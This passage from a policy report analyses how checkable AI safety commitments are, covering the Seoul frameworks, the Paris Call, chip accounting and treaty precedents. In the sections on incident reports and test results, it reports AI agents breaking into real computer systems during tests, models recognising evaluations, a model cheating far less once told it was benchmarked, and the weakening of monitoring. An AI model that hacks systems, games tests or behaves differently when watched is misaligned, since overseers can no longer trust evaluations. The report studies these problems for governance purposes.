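SaferAI's assessment was harsher. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve documents scores of 8 to 35 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

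Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of the twelve on every criterion would score 52 per cent. The remaining marks were for things that no company was doing fully. Companies generally failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or look systematically for risks they had not thought of.

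A low score does not show that a company broke its promise. The Seoul text overlaps with some of SaferAI's 65 criteria, since companies undertook to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. But it does not require numerical thresholds, and many of the criteria go well beyond it. SaferAI had to supply a standard that the signatories had left out, as the Toronto analysts did with the G7's promises, and a different assessor could reasonably have chosen a more generous one.

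The larger limit is that METR and SaferAI reviewed only documents. A careful framework that a company ignores would score higher than a thin one that it follows. SaferAI therefore measured the quality of companies' promises, and outsiders have much less evidence about whether companies kept them.

### Arguments after the deadline

The Seoul text also has a transparency clause with no deadline. Under it, companies are to explain publicly how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. It led to the best-known accusation of a breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published safety information about it only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The parliamentarians could show exactly how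 long the delay was, but the dispute was never resolved because the clause set no deadline for publishing.

There was no such argument over xAI's draft. The company had promised an updated version within three months, and when it missed the May 2025 deadline, a watchdog group noticed at once. The final version came out in August.

Companies can also change the standards that outsiders judge them by. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The revised document is public, and anyone can compare it with the old one. But a company that loosens its own threshold before reaching it has not broken its Seoul commitments.

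The voluntary frameworks have since acquired some legal weight. Stelling and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's frontier AI law both use them. The promise by 20 companies to publish a document was therefore easier for lawmakers to build on than a promise to be responsible would have been.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 instead wrote a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions and was written under the G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. Developers answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks and how they label AI-generated content, and they are supposed to update their answers every year. The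 OECD publishes the reports. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many Japanese firms.

| | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| What does a company publish? | Its own safety framework, in any format | Answers to a common questionnaire |
| How often? | Once, by February 2025, with later updates left open | Every year |
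| Who takes part? | Companies on a list | Any developer that chooses to report |
| Who receives it? | The public | The OECD, which publishes it |
| Can a company be late? | Yes | Only with an update |
| Who has graded it? | SaferAI | The OECD summarises the answers and does not grade them |

The common questions ought to make the Hiroshima answers easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks, just as a common template helped with the biodiversity reports. But Hiroshima has no fixed list of participants, so a tracker can't make the easiest check, which is whether each one has reported. When Mistral AI publishes no framework, a tracker can name it as a Seoul signatory that has not delivered, but a company that never answers the Hiroshima questionnaire has not broken a commitment.

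A company can also comply with the OECD's yearly reporting framework without having any thresholds, as long as it says so truthfully. The Seoul text requires thresholds, so a company that leaves them out of its framework invites criticism. The OECD questionnaire is probably useful mainly because it is repeated, since a change between two years' answers may reveal that a company has quietly dropped a practice.

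### Self-policing at the White House

The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima reports did not satisfy demands for firmer control, and in late September 2026 technology companies signed another accord after a White House meeting. The accord is "morally binding", and signatories are to "self-police" their AI development, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). The signing followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing.

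Self-policing establishes who judges compliance, but it rules out verification because the company controls the evidence and gives the verdict. Even a company that policed itself strictly would have no way to convince anyone else that it had.

Outsiders can sometimes score such promises anyway. In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on topics such as outside testing and security. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), wrote a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

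The 17 per cent shows how little companies disclosed about their security, but it does not measure how secure the weights were. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and the study gave no credit for what they kept to themselves. The Toronto analysts have a similar rule. The eleven companies may therefore have had safeguards they did not disclose.

### Why Britain refused the 2025 Paris statement

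Vague wording, which hosts use to attract signatures, seems to have lost France one in February 2025. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, and a government spokesperson said that it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on harder questions of national security. This complaint runs against the pattern in the Bernauer and Spilker studies of environmental treaties, which found that governments tend to avoid precise texts.

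Britain raised two objections to the statement, and only the first was about vagueness. The second was that the statement left out a subject, which exact targets on energy use and access to AI would not have fixed. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, which fits its claim that it wanted something more specific. The United States also refused to sign, and critics suspected that Britain was following its ally, though the government denied it.

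Britain's later choices make lack of clarity seem a less important motive. It did not join the Call for Control, in which leaders asked for independent evaluation and possible international verification, and apparently did not join the Paris Call of November 2026 either. By then, Stanciuc reported, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was hoping to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. That plan may have given Britain reasons to avoid somebody else's text. Lack of clarity explains the American choices even less well, since the United States stayed out of the Paris statement but a year later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains no number, date or reporting duty.

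Vague wording can therefore lead a country not to sign, but the British case is a single example with several possible explanations. The French declaration still had about twice as many signatory countries as the Bletchley one. The absences mattered because two of the countries most involved in testing advanced AI did not sign.

### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a smaller meeting in Paris, where governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The list of signatories is disputed.

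The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company.

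The shorter list of states is almost certainly correct. Stanciuc and Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, give six countries and ten companies. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer cooperation but did not sign. The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly the governments that the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists as taking part in the meeting, so someone in The Hague may have copied the attendance list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended, but the United States is on neither list. Google and Meta both signed in Seoul but not this time.

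The copies also differ by one word. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) name "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as areas that need urgent results. The Canadian version omits "verification". Canada published its copy about an hour before the Élysée posted the English text, so the word may have been a late addition, or someone may have worked from an older draft. The omission made little practical difference, because the sentence describes what the participants agreed was urgent and nobody undertook to verify anything.

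This confusion makes the Call harder to check later, because the first of the six questions is who must act. If a critic complained in 2027 that Sierra Leone had not done its part, a Dutch government page would support the complaint and a Canadian one would contradict it.

### What the Paris Call requires

Unlike the leaders behind the Call for Control, the signatories in Paris promised to act themselves, and some of their promises are fairly definite. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. This is the easiest government duty to check, because an outsider could find out whether each of the six governments has such a channel, but none of them has a deadline for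 opening one.

The clause on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Either phrase alone would let a company refuse a particular test. The second is worse, because a company that has never let in an outside evaluator could argue that refusing is consistent with its existing practice.

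Another sentence seems to demand more, committing all signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation and without the qualifier "as appropriate". But where an authority has not set or recognised any standards, there is nothing to comply with. And if this sentence requires outside evaluation while the developers' clause makes it optional, a company will naturally rely on the developers' clause.

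Other passages require even less. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which a single meeting would satisfy. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. The public will be able to see whether the repository exists, but the signatories decide which findings are sensitive, and the Call does not name anyone to run it.

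### A small circle with different interests

Six governments and ten companies is a small group compared with New Delhi's, but the wording is still full of hedges. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Call lacks teeth, according to the headline of Stanciuc's article. The criticism is unsurprising, since CeSIA had helped organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits for AI by the end of 2026, and the Call has none. Nichols, who is less critical, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

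Five of the six governments, all but France, had already signed the Call for Control, so they can't have disagreed much. The companies had more to disagree about. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers, while Hugging Face's business depends on models that anyone can download. In the Call, developers "acknowledge the risk" of abliteration, a way of altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and stress the benefits of open models in the same clause. No developer promises to do anything about the risk. This looks like the disagreement Klabbers describes, worded so that both sides could sign.

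Firm wording would also burden the companies most. According to Underdal, a text's commitments can be no stronger than its most reluctant party will accept, and a group of 16 can contain a party as reluctant as any in a group of 90. The Call for Control suggests that Macron could have got firmer language on testing from the governments alone, but the text would then have covered companies that had not agreed to it.

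The Seoul commitments show, however, that companies can accept an exact duty. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed both the Seoul and Paris texts. In Seoul they made one dated commitment, to publish a document that each could write for itself. In Paris they accepted a wider set of duties, and the hedges are concentrated in those that would have let outsiders into their laboratories. The Antalya pledge on AI and climate is similarly hedged in its passages on who pays for power grids.

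Mistral AI had not published the framework it promised in Seoul by the time of SaferAI's December 2025 assessment. Eleven months later, it was among the first to sign the new text in Paris. That text includes the Seoul commitments in the "groundwork" for cooperation, but it contains no request for companies that missed the earlier deadline to meet those commitments now.

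## Reasons AI commitments are hard to check apart from their wording

The most heavily hedged passages of the Paris Call concern outside testing of AI models. Even without the hedges, an outsider might have been unable to say whether a company had tested its models properly, because the evidence is on the company's own computers and researchers disagree about what a proper test is. The main rival explanation for why so few AI commitments are ever measured is that their subject is hard to observe, however they are worded.

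Two weapons treaties help to separate the effects of breadth and subject, because nearly every country belongs to both and only one has inspectors.

### Two weapons treaties with nearly the same members

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to Just Peace The Hague's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. The Biological Weapons Convention dates from the 1970s and has nearly 190 members. Both ban a whole class of weapons but allow peaceful uses of the materials that go into them.

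Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors from the treaty's own organisation check these declarations on site. Between April 1997 and June 2014 the inspectors carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society, and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. Fourteen countries declared a total of 97 chemical weapons factories, all of which have since been destroyed or converted to peaceful use.

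The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system works less well against a government that lies, because routine inspections are cooperative and start from what the country has declared. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its government had kept using chemical weapons. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

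The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and does not require members to declare factories. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of it. In 1995 the members began negotiating an additional agreement with declarations and visits, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence work and company secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed.

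Breadth alone therefore does not determine whether governments can verify a treaty. But the search for consensus still mattered in 2001 because one powerful government's refusal was enough to end the talks, another example of Underdal's law.

The American objections had some basis in how biological weapons differ from chemical ones. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, so inspectors can concentrate on large plants. For example, a country must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas also used to make plastics. No such threshold would work for anthrax, because a single vial can grow into a dangerous quantity within weeks, in equipment that also makes vaccines. American chemical companies had supported inspections, while drug companies feared losing trade secrets. Timing also helped the chemical treaty, because governments finished it just after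 the Cold War, when the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of their stocks.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites to cover | Thousands of declared factories | Potentially any laboratory or fermentation plant | Relatively few large data centres, unless developers spread the work out |
| Dual use | Quantity helps to separate weapons from commerce | Quantity helps very little | The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one |
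| Commercial secrecy | Industry accepted inspections | Drug companies resisted | A thief who copies a model's files has the whole product |
| Major powers | The United States and Russia wanted inspections | The United States rejected them in 2001 | Neither the United States nor China joined the Call for Control, which raised verification |

AI resembles chemical weapons in its number of sites and biological weapons in its secrecy. The chemical and biological weapons treaties are only two cases, and they also differ in age and history, so comparing them can show that breadth is not decisive but not which other factor matters most.

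### How a verifier could check a rule about AI

A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises, describes AI verification as independently attesting to properties such as how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developers tested it properly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, broke the task into steps. They adapted their framework from the one that nuclear inspectors use. Companies and governments would first declare their large computing sites and what they used them for. The verifier would then check four things:

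- The declared work is what actually took place.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared sites did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared sites.

A system like this is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations of each of the first three kinds but only 20 per cent of hidden sites. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site, so the chance of catching it would be about 20 per cent.

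Baker and colleagues found six largely independent ways to check AI commitments. Three rely on hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the human methods with fairly little preparation, but a determined cheat could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers solve many remaining problems.

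*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which agreements governments could verify if they adopted them immediately, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
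| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to emergencies on AI computers | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most proposals for controlling advanced AI belong in the second row from the bottom. By this estimate, the rival explanation was right about them in 2025, but that could change.

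Secrecy is the main political obstacle, since a government that lets rivals inspect its AI computing may reveal military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that a data centre's hardware record a short code, or fingerprint, for each model and dataset as it runs, without revealing the contents. The owner would later take the full files to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. If the files matched the fingerprints, the verifier would test them there, and only the results would leave the building. Some existing chips have security features that could support this, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions of these features.

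Researchers disagree about how far people could make up for missing verification technology. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on whistleblowers and interviews alone, while Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect these methods to be effective. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. If so, part of the apparent technical barrier is a refusal to let inspectors in, which depends on governments' interests.

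### What a clause would have to specify

An outsider can already observe a fair amount about AI, but mostly not enough to judge a promise that lacks definitions.

| Subject | What a clause would have to specify | What an outsider still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | The size that counts, whose sites to add together, a date for declarations, and inspectors' right to enter | What the chips are doing |
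| Chip supplies | Which chips count, the starting stock, a duty to report sales and moves, and who keeps the register | Where smuggled chips went |
| Published documents | Who publishes, the required contents, the date, and what the publisher may leave out | Whether the company follows the document |
| Incident reports | What counts as an incident, when the clock starts, who receives the report, and a duty to search | What nobody looked for |
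| Test results | The version of the model, the test, the tester, the tester's access, and who controls the write-up | Whether the model behaves the same way in use |

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start work at once, visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Deciding which sites count is harder. If a clause covers sites with more than 10,000 chips, a company could split 80,000 chips evenly among ten sites and declare none of them. Developers are getting better at training one model across many locations, so the loophole is realistic. Baker and colleagues avoid it by adding up all the chips under one owner's control. The threshold would also need regular revision, because today's industrial computing power may be available to consumers in a few years.

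Counting chips does not show what they are used for. To check a limit on the size of training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for the chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 6.5 million of those hours were used, 0.7 million remain unexplained. If a forbidden training run needed 5 million, it could not have fit into that month's gap, but after eight such months the gap would be 5.6 million and the owner could no longer rule out the run. A clause therefore has to set the accounting period as well as the limit.

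Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a verifier can follow them from the factory. Chips could also report their own location by replying to a known server. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends its request, it must come from within 400 kilometres. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device near the server could then answer in its place. A clause would also have to specify whether it covers powerful gaming chips, which Harack and colleagues note are nearly as capable as specialised ones.

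**Documents.** Publication is the easiest of the five to check, and a clause can also make a document's contents checkable. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most powerful models must consider four risks by default: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. A reader can see whether a company has covered all four. Most large Western developers had signed by January 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), but Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had signed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. A clause that only required a report would let the company decide that scope.

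In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests, because a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 records, but it missed some that staff found in August while preparing files for METR. Those records included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

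If a clause had required a report within 15 days of an incident, Anthropic would have missed the deadline for the January break-in by months without knowing it. A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer, but it favours companies that do not look. A checkable clause would therefore need a duty to search, and perhaps a duty to show the records to an outsider, since preparing them for METR exposed the gap. Without a duty to search, a company that reports no incidents may be safe or may not have looked.

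### Why test results are weak evidence

Outside testing, which summit declarations often treat as the answer to companies judging themselves, depends on those companies granting access. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2.

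Access can also come with conditions. METR's pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 relied on remote use of the model and some information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR took no payment and disclosed all this, so readers can allow for it. METR had far more internal information for a separate published assessment of Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which suggests that companies can give outsiders much more than they usually do. Still, under this report's definition of verification, a test counts for less when the assessed company supplies part of the evidence and can edit the findings.

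Even with full access, testers would face another problem, because models increasingly recognise tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases. This left the testers with almost no cases in which the model seemed unaware, though their results could still be accurate, since a model that suspects a test may behave as it would otherwise.

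Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring behaviour. In its automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each record, and a judge model then scores it. The judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43 per cent of the records for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent of those for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the choices changed. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nothing was at stake.

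One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, and in some runs first told them in one sentence that they were in a benchmark.

| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

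Under a rule that a model must cheat in no more than 10 per cent of tests, Fable 5.2 would pass if a sentence announced the test and fail if it did not. The sentence also exaggerates the newer model's progress, which is 46 points with it and 23 points without it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have taken the sentence as a hint to play fair, which is not quite the same as hiding bad behaviour from a tester.

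Volkswagen's diesel cars show that even a precisely worded rule can be hard to check. The company's software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. The legal limit was a number and the tests were official, but the results misled regulators until researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Developers could similarly watch AI models at work, usually by having another model review their actions and written reasoning. But the AI Security Institute found that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

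A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model is stronger evidence than a test that finds none. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model can do it, whether or not it detected the test. If the tester fails, the model may lack the ability, it may have withheld the answer, or the tester may have used the wrong method. A promise to act when a test finds a dangerous ability is therefore easier to check than a promise that a model has none.

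### Which questions better wording could answer now

The difficulties of observing AI bear on some of the six questions far more than on others.

| Question | What drafters could settle now | What waits for better measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Named companies, or every owner of more than a set number of chips | Nothing |
| What act? | Publishing, declaring, admitting inspectors | Whether safeguards are adequate |
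| How much? | Numbers of chips, chip-hours or reports | Levels of risk |
| By when? | A date, or an event such as a model's release | A deadline tied to a level of risk |
| Reported to whom? | A named body | Nothing |
| Judged by whom? | A named assessor with a right of access | The standard for judging safety |

Measurement problems can explain why governments failed to agree on the shared risk thresholds they had planned in Seoul. They cannot explain why the New Delhi declaration has no date and no reporting duty, because governments can set a deadline without being able to measure risk. Governments may have seen no point in requiring reports on risk levels they could not measure meaningfully, but they could still have required reports on chips, incidents and published frameworks.

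An exact numerical limit can also be checkable and still fail to serve its purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on the computing power used for training, or a maximum score on a test, may not capture a goal such as preventing dangerous abilities. Their methods could establish that a company had stayed under the limit but not that its model was safe, and they treat choosing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart use computing power only as a stand-in for risk because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. Governments could have fixed the missing definitions in the biodiversity targets by agreeing on what counts as a degraded ecosystem, but agreement among negotiators cannot make an AI safeguard adequate.

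Some definitions in AI policy depend mainly on agreement between governments. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for over a decade under a UN weapons convention. In 2025 they were still arguing about whether the definition should include the word "lethal", and whether a weapon must "identify" targets as well as select and engage them. According to Bruun and colleagues, these seemingly technical disputes reflect governments' interests in how many weapons an agreement would cover. Better measurement would not settle them. Even with an agreed definition, inspectors would still have to check the kind of AI that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify.

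Choosing who judges compliance is also mostly a question of interests. Drafters can name the UK AI Security Institute, METR or an international body in one line, but the assessor needs a right of access that companies cannot withdraw. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have that right at declared sites because governments accepted it when they joined. The American government refused even a limited version for biological laboratories, although the proposed text by then described the visits in detail.

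## Ways to combine wide endorsement with checkable duties

Nearly every government has accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a text can have wide support and still contain duties that outsiders can check. No AI text does both yet. Defenders of broad AI declarations usually argue that these texts are useful in other ways, or that governments can add firmer rules later.

### The case for broad texts

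The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, China's leaders now repeatedly praise Bletchley, and concern about catastrophic risks has grown in China's AI community since the summit. That concern may have grown more because AI models improved a great deal over the same months than because of the summit.

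There is better evidence that common terms spread. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise a meeting of policy specialists in July 2026. Participants noted that Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international AI safety reports, a series that began at Bletchley. Shared categories make it easier to compare what two governments have done. But scientists wrote those reports, so the example is stronger evidence for expert panels than for negotiated declarations.

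Broad forums also include states without AI industries. All 193 UN members could take part in the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and several specialists there saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A text that all governments write will therefore differ from one that a few AI powers write in its contents as well as in its softer verbs.

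Kenddrick Chan and Chris Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, see two risks for global AI governance, "hollowness" and "fragmentation". They associate hollowness with new mechanisms such as the UN's, and fragmentation with competing G7-led and China-led regimes. A strict agreement among a few like-minded countries would reduce hollowness but probably increase fragmentation.

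The most ambitious claim for broad texts is that they are a first step. Three years before the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) argued that states could begin with a framework convention, a treaty of broad principles, and negotiate detailed protocols afterwards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews similar proposals. Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos prefer a framework to separate treaties, and Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have listed nine protocols that could follow a framework convention.

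### From Vienna to Montreal

The strongest precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) did not limit any chemical. It mentions chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that did much of the damage, only in an annex on research. The annex lists them among substances that might affect ozone, along with carbon dioxide and water.

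In September 1987, a conference of fifty-five states and the European Economic Community adopted a second text, UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

| Question | Vienna, 1985 | Montreal, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | "The Parties" | Each party, with a later start for developing countries that used little |
| What act? | "Appropriate measures" | Limiting production and consumption of eight listed chemicals |
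| How much? | No amount | For CFCs, at most the 1986 level, then 80% of it, then 50% |
| By when? | No date | July 1989, July 1993 and July 1998 |
| Reported to whom? | The secretariat, in a form and at intervals to be decided | The secretariat, within nine months of the end of each year |
| Judged by whom? | Nobody, apart from procedures for disputes between parties | A procedure to be agreed at the first meeting |

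The negotiators also weighted each chemical by the harm it does to ozone, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country made 80,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0) and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986. Its weighted production was 80,000 + 40,000 = 120,000 tonnes. If it imported 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 30,000, its consumption was 100,000 tonnes. Its limit would fall to 80,000 tonnes in July 1993 and 50,000 in July 1998, and it could cut whichever chemical was cheaper to give up.

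Even the Montreal Protocol had no body to judge compliance at first. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, recounts that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure late in the talks, and that some Europeans saw it as a tactic to clutter the agenda. Negotiators postponed the matter, and the parties set up a five-member committee on an interim basis in 1990 and agreed on a fuller procedure in 1992.

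The committee, later enlarged to ten members, could discuss cases, publicise them and make recommendations. It invited 16 governments that had persistently failed to send data to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought data to the meeting or sent them shortly before. A threat to cut Mauritania off from the fund that the parties had created to help developing countries got almost immediate results. Victor found that the committee focused far more on missing data than on whether the data were accurate.

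### Why the second step came so quickly

The Vienna Convention deserves only part of the credit. It did not take effect until September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol, which was supposed to build on it. Its main contribution was a negotiating process that could continue toward a further agreement. Two months after the Vienna conference, UNEP's governing council took the decision that led to the Montreal conference.

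Events outside the negotiations mattered more. According to Capital Chemist, British scientists reported in May 1985 that ozone levels over Antarctica were far lower than anyone had predicted, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, saw a business opportunity in substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, add that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that DuPont faced the threat of regulation at home. International rules would create a market for its more expensive replacements. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes an industry that first opposed binding rules and then supported them.

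The American government also pushed hard for the Montreal Protocol, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives it much of the credit. His *Of Montreal and Kyoto* notes that the US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously but voted 95–0 against the approach that became the Kyoto Protocol. Climate negotiators had also started with a framework convention, so the two-step method does not explain the difference. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the few firms making ozone-depleting chemicals also had the substitutes.

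*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names clear scientific consensus as another condition of the Montreal Protocol's success. That overstates the consensus in 1987, when scientists had not yet settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone losses. A plausible and measurable danger seems to have been enough.

| Condition | Ozone, 1985–1987 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A few chemical companies | A few companies build the most capable models |
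| Something to count | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Chips and computing time, but not risk |
| Substitutes | The producers could sell them | No harmless product does the job of a powerful model |
| Visible warning | Measured ozone loss | Break-ins by AI agents, but no agreed measure of danger |
| Fear of rules at home | American firms expected them | Developers already face them in the EU and California |
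| A leading government pushing | The United States | The United States signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris declaration of November 2026 |
| Rivalry | Mainly commercial | Commercial and military |

AI has the conditions that make a rule practical to write, but it lacks most of those that made governments and companies want one on ozone. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. They want preparations now, including better ways for companies to share information with governments, because companies hold most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. An AI crisis might also unfold much faster than ozone loss did, so diplomats might not have two years to draft a rule.

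### Designs that keep the breadth, and their price

The ozone treaties let governments opt in to some duties and opt out of others. A government joining the Vienna Convention may declare that it accepts compulsory arbitration or the International Court of Justice for disputes. Because the declaration is optional, it doesn't deter governments from signing, but the governments that matter most may never make it. New annexes bind every party that does not object in writing within six months, and the other parties learn who objected. Annexes may cover only scientific, technical and administrative matters. An AI treaty could probably handle incident definitions and reporting templates this way, but not a limit on computing power.

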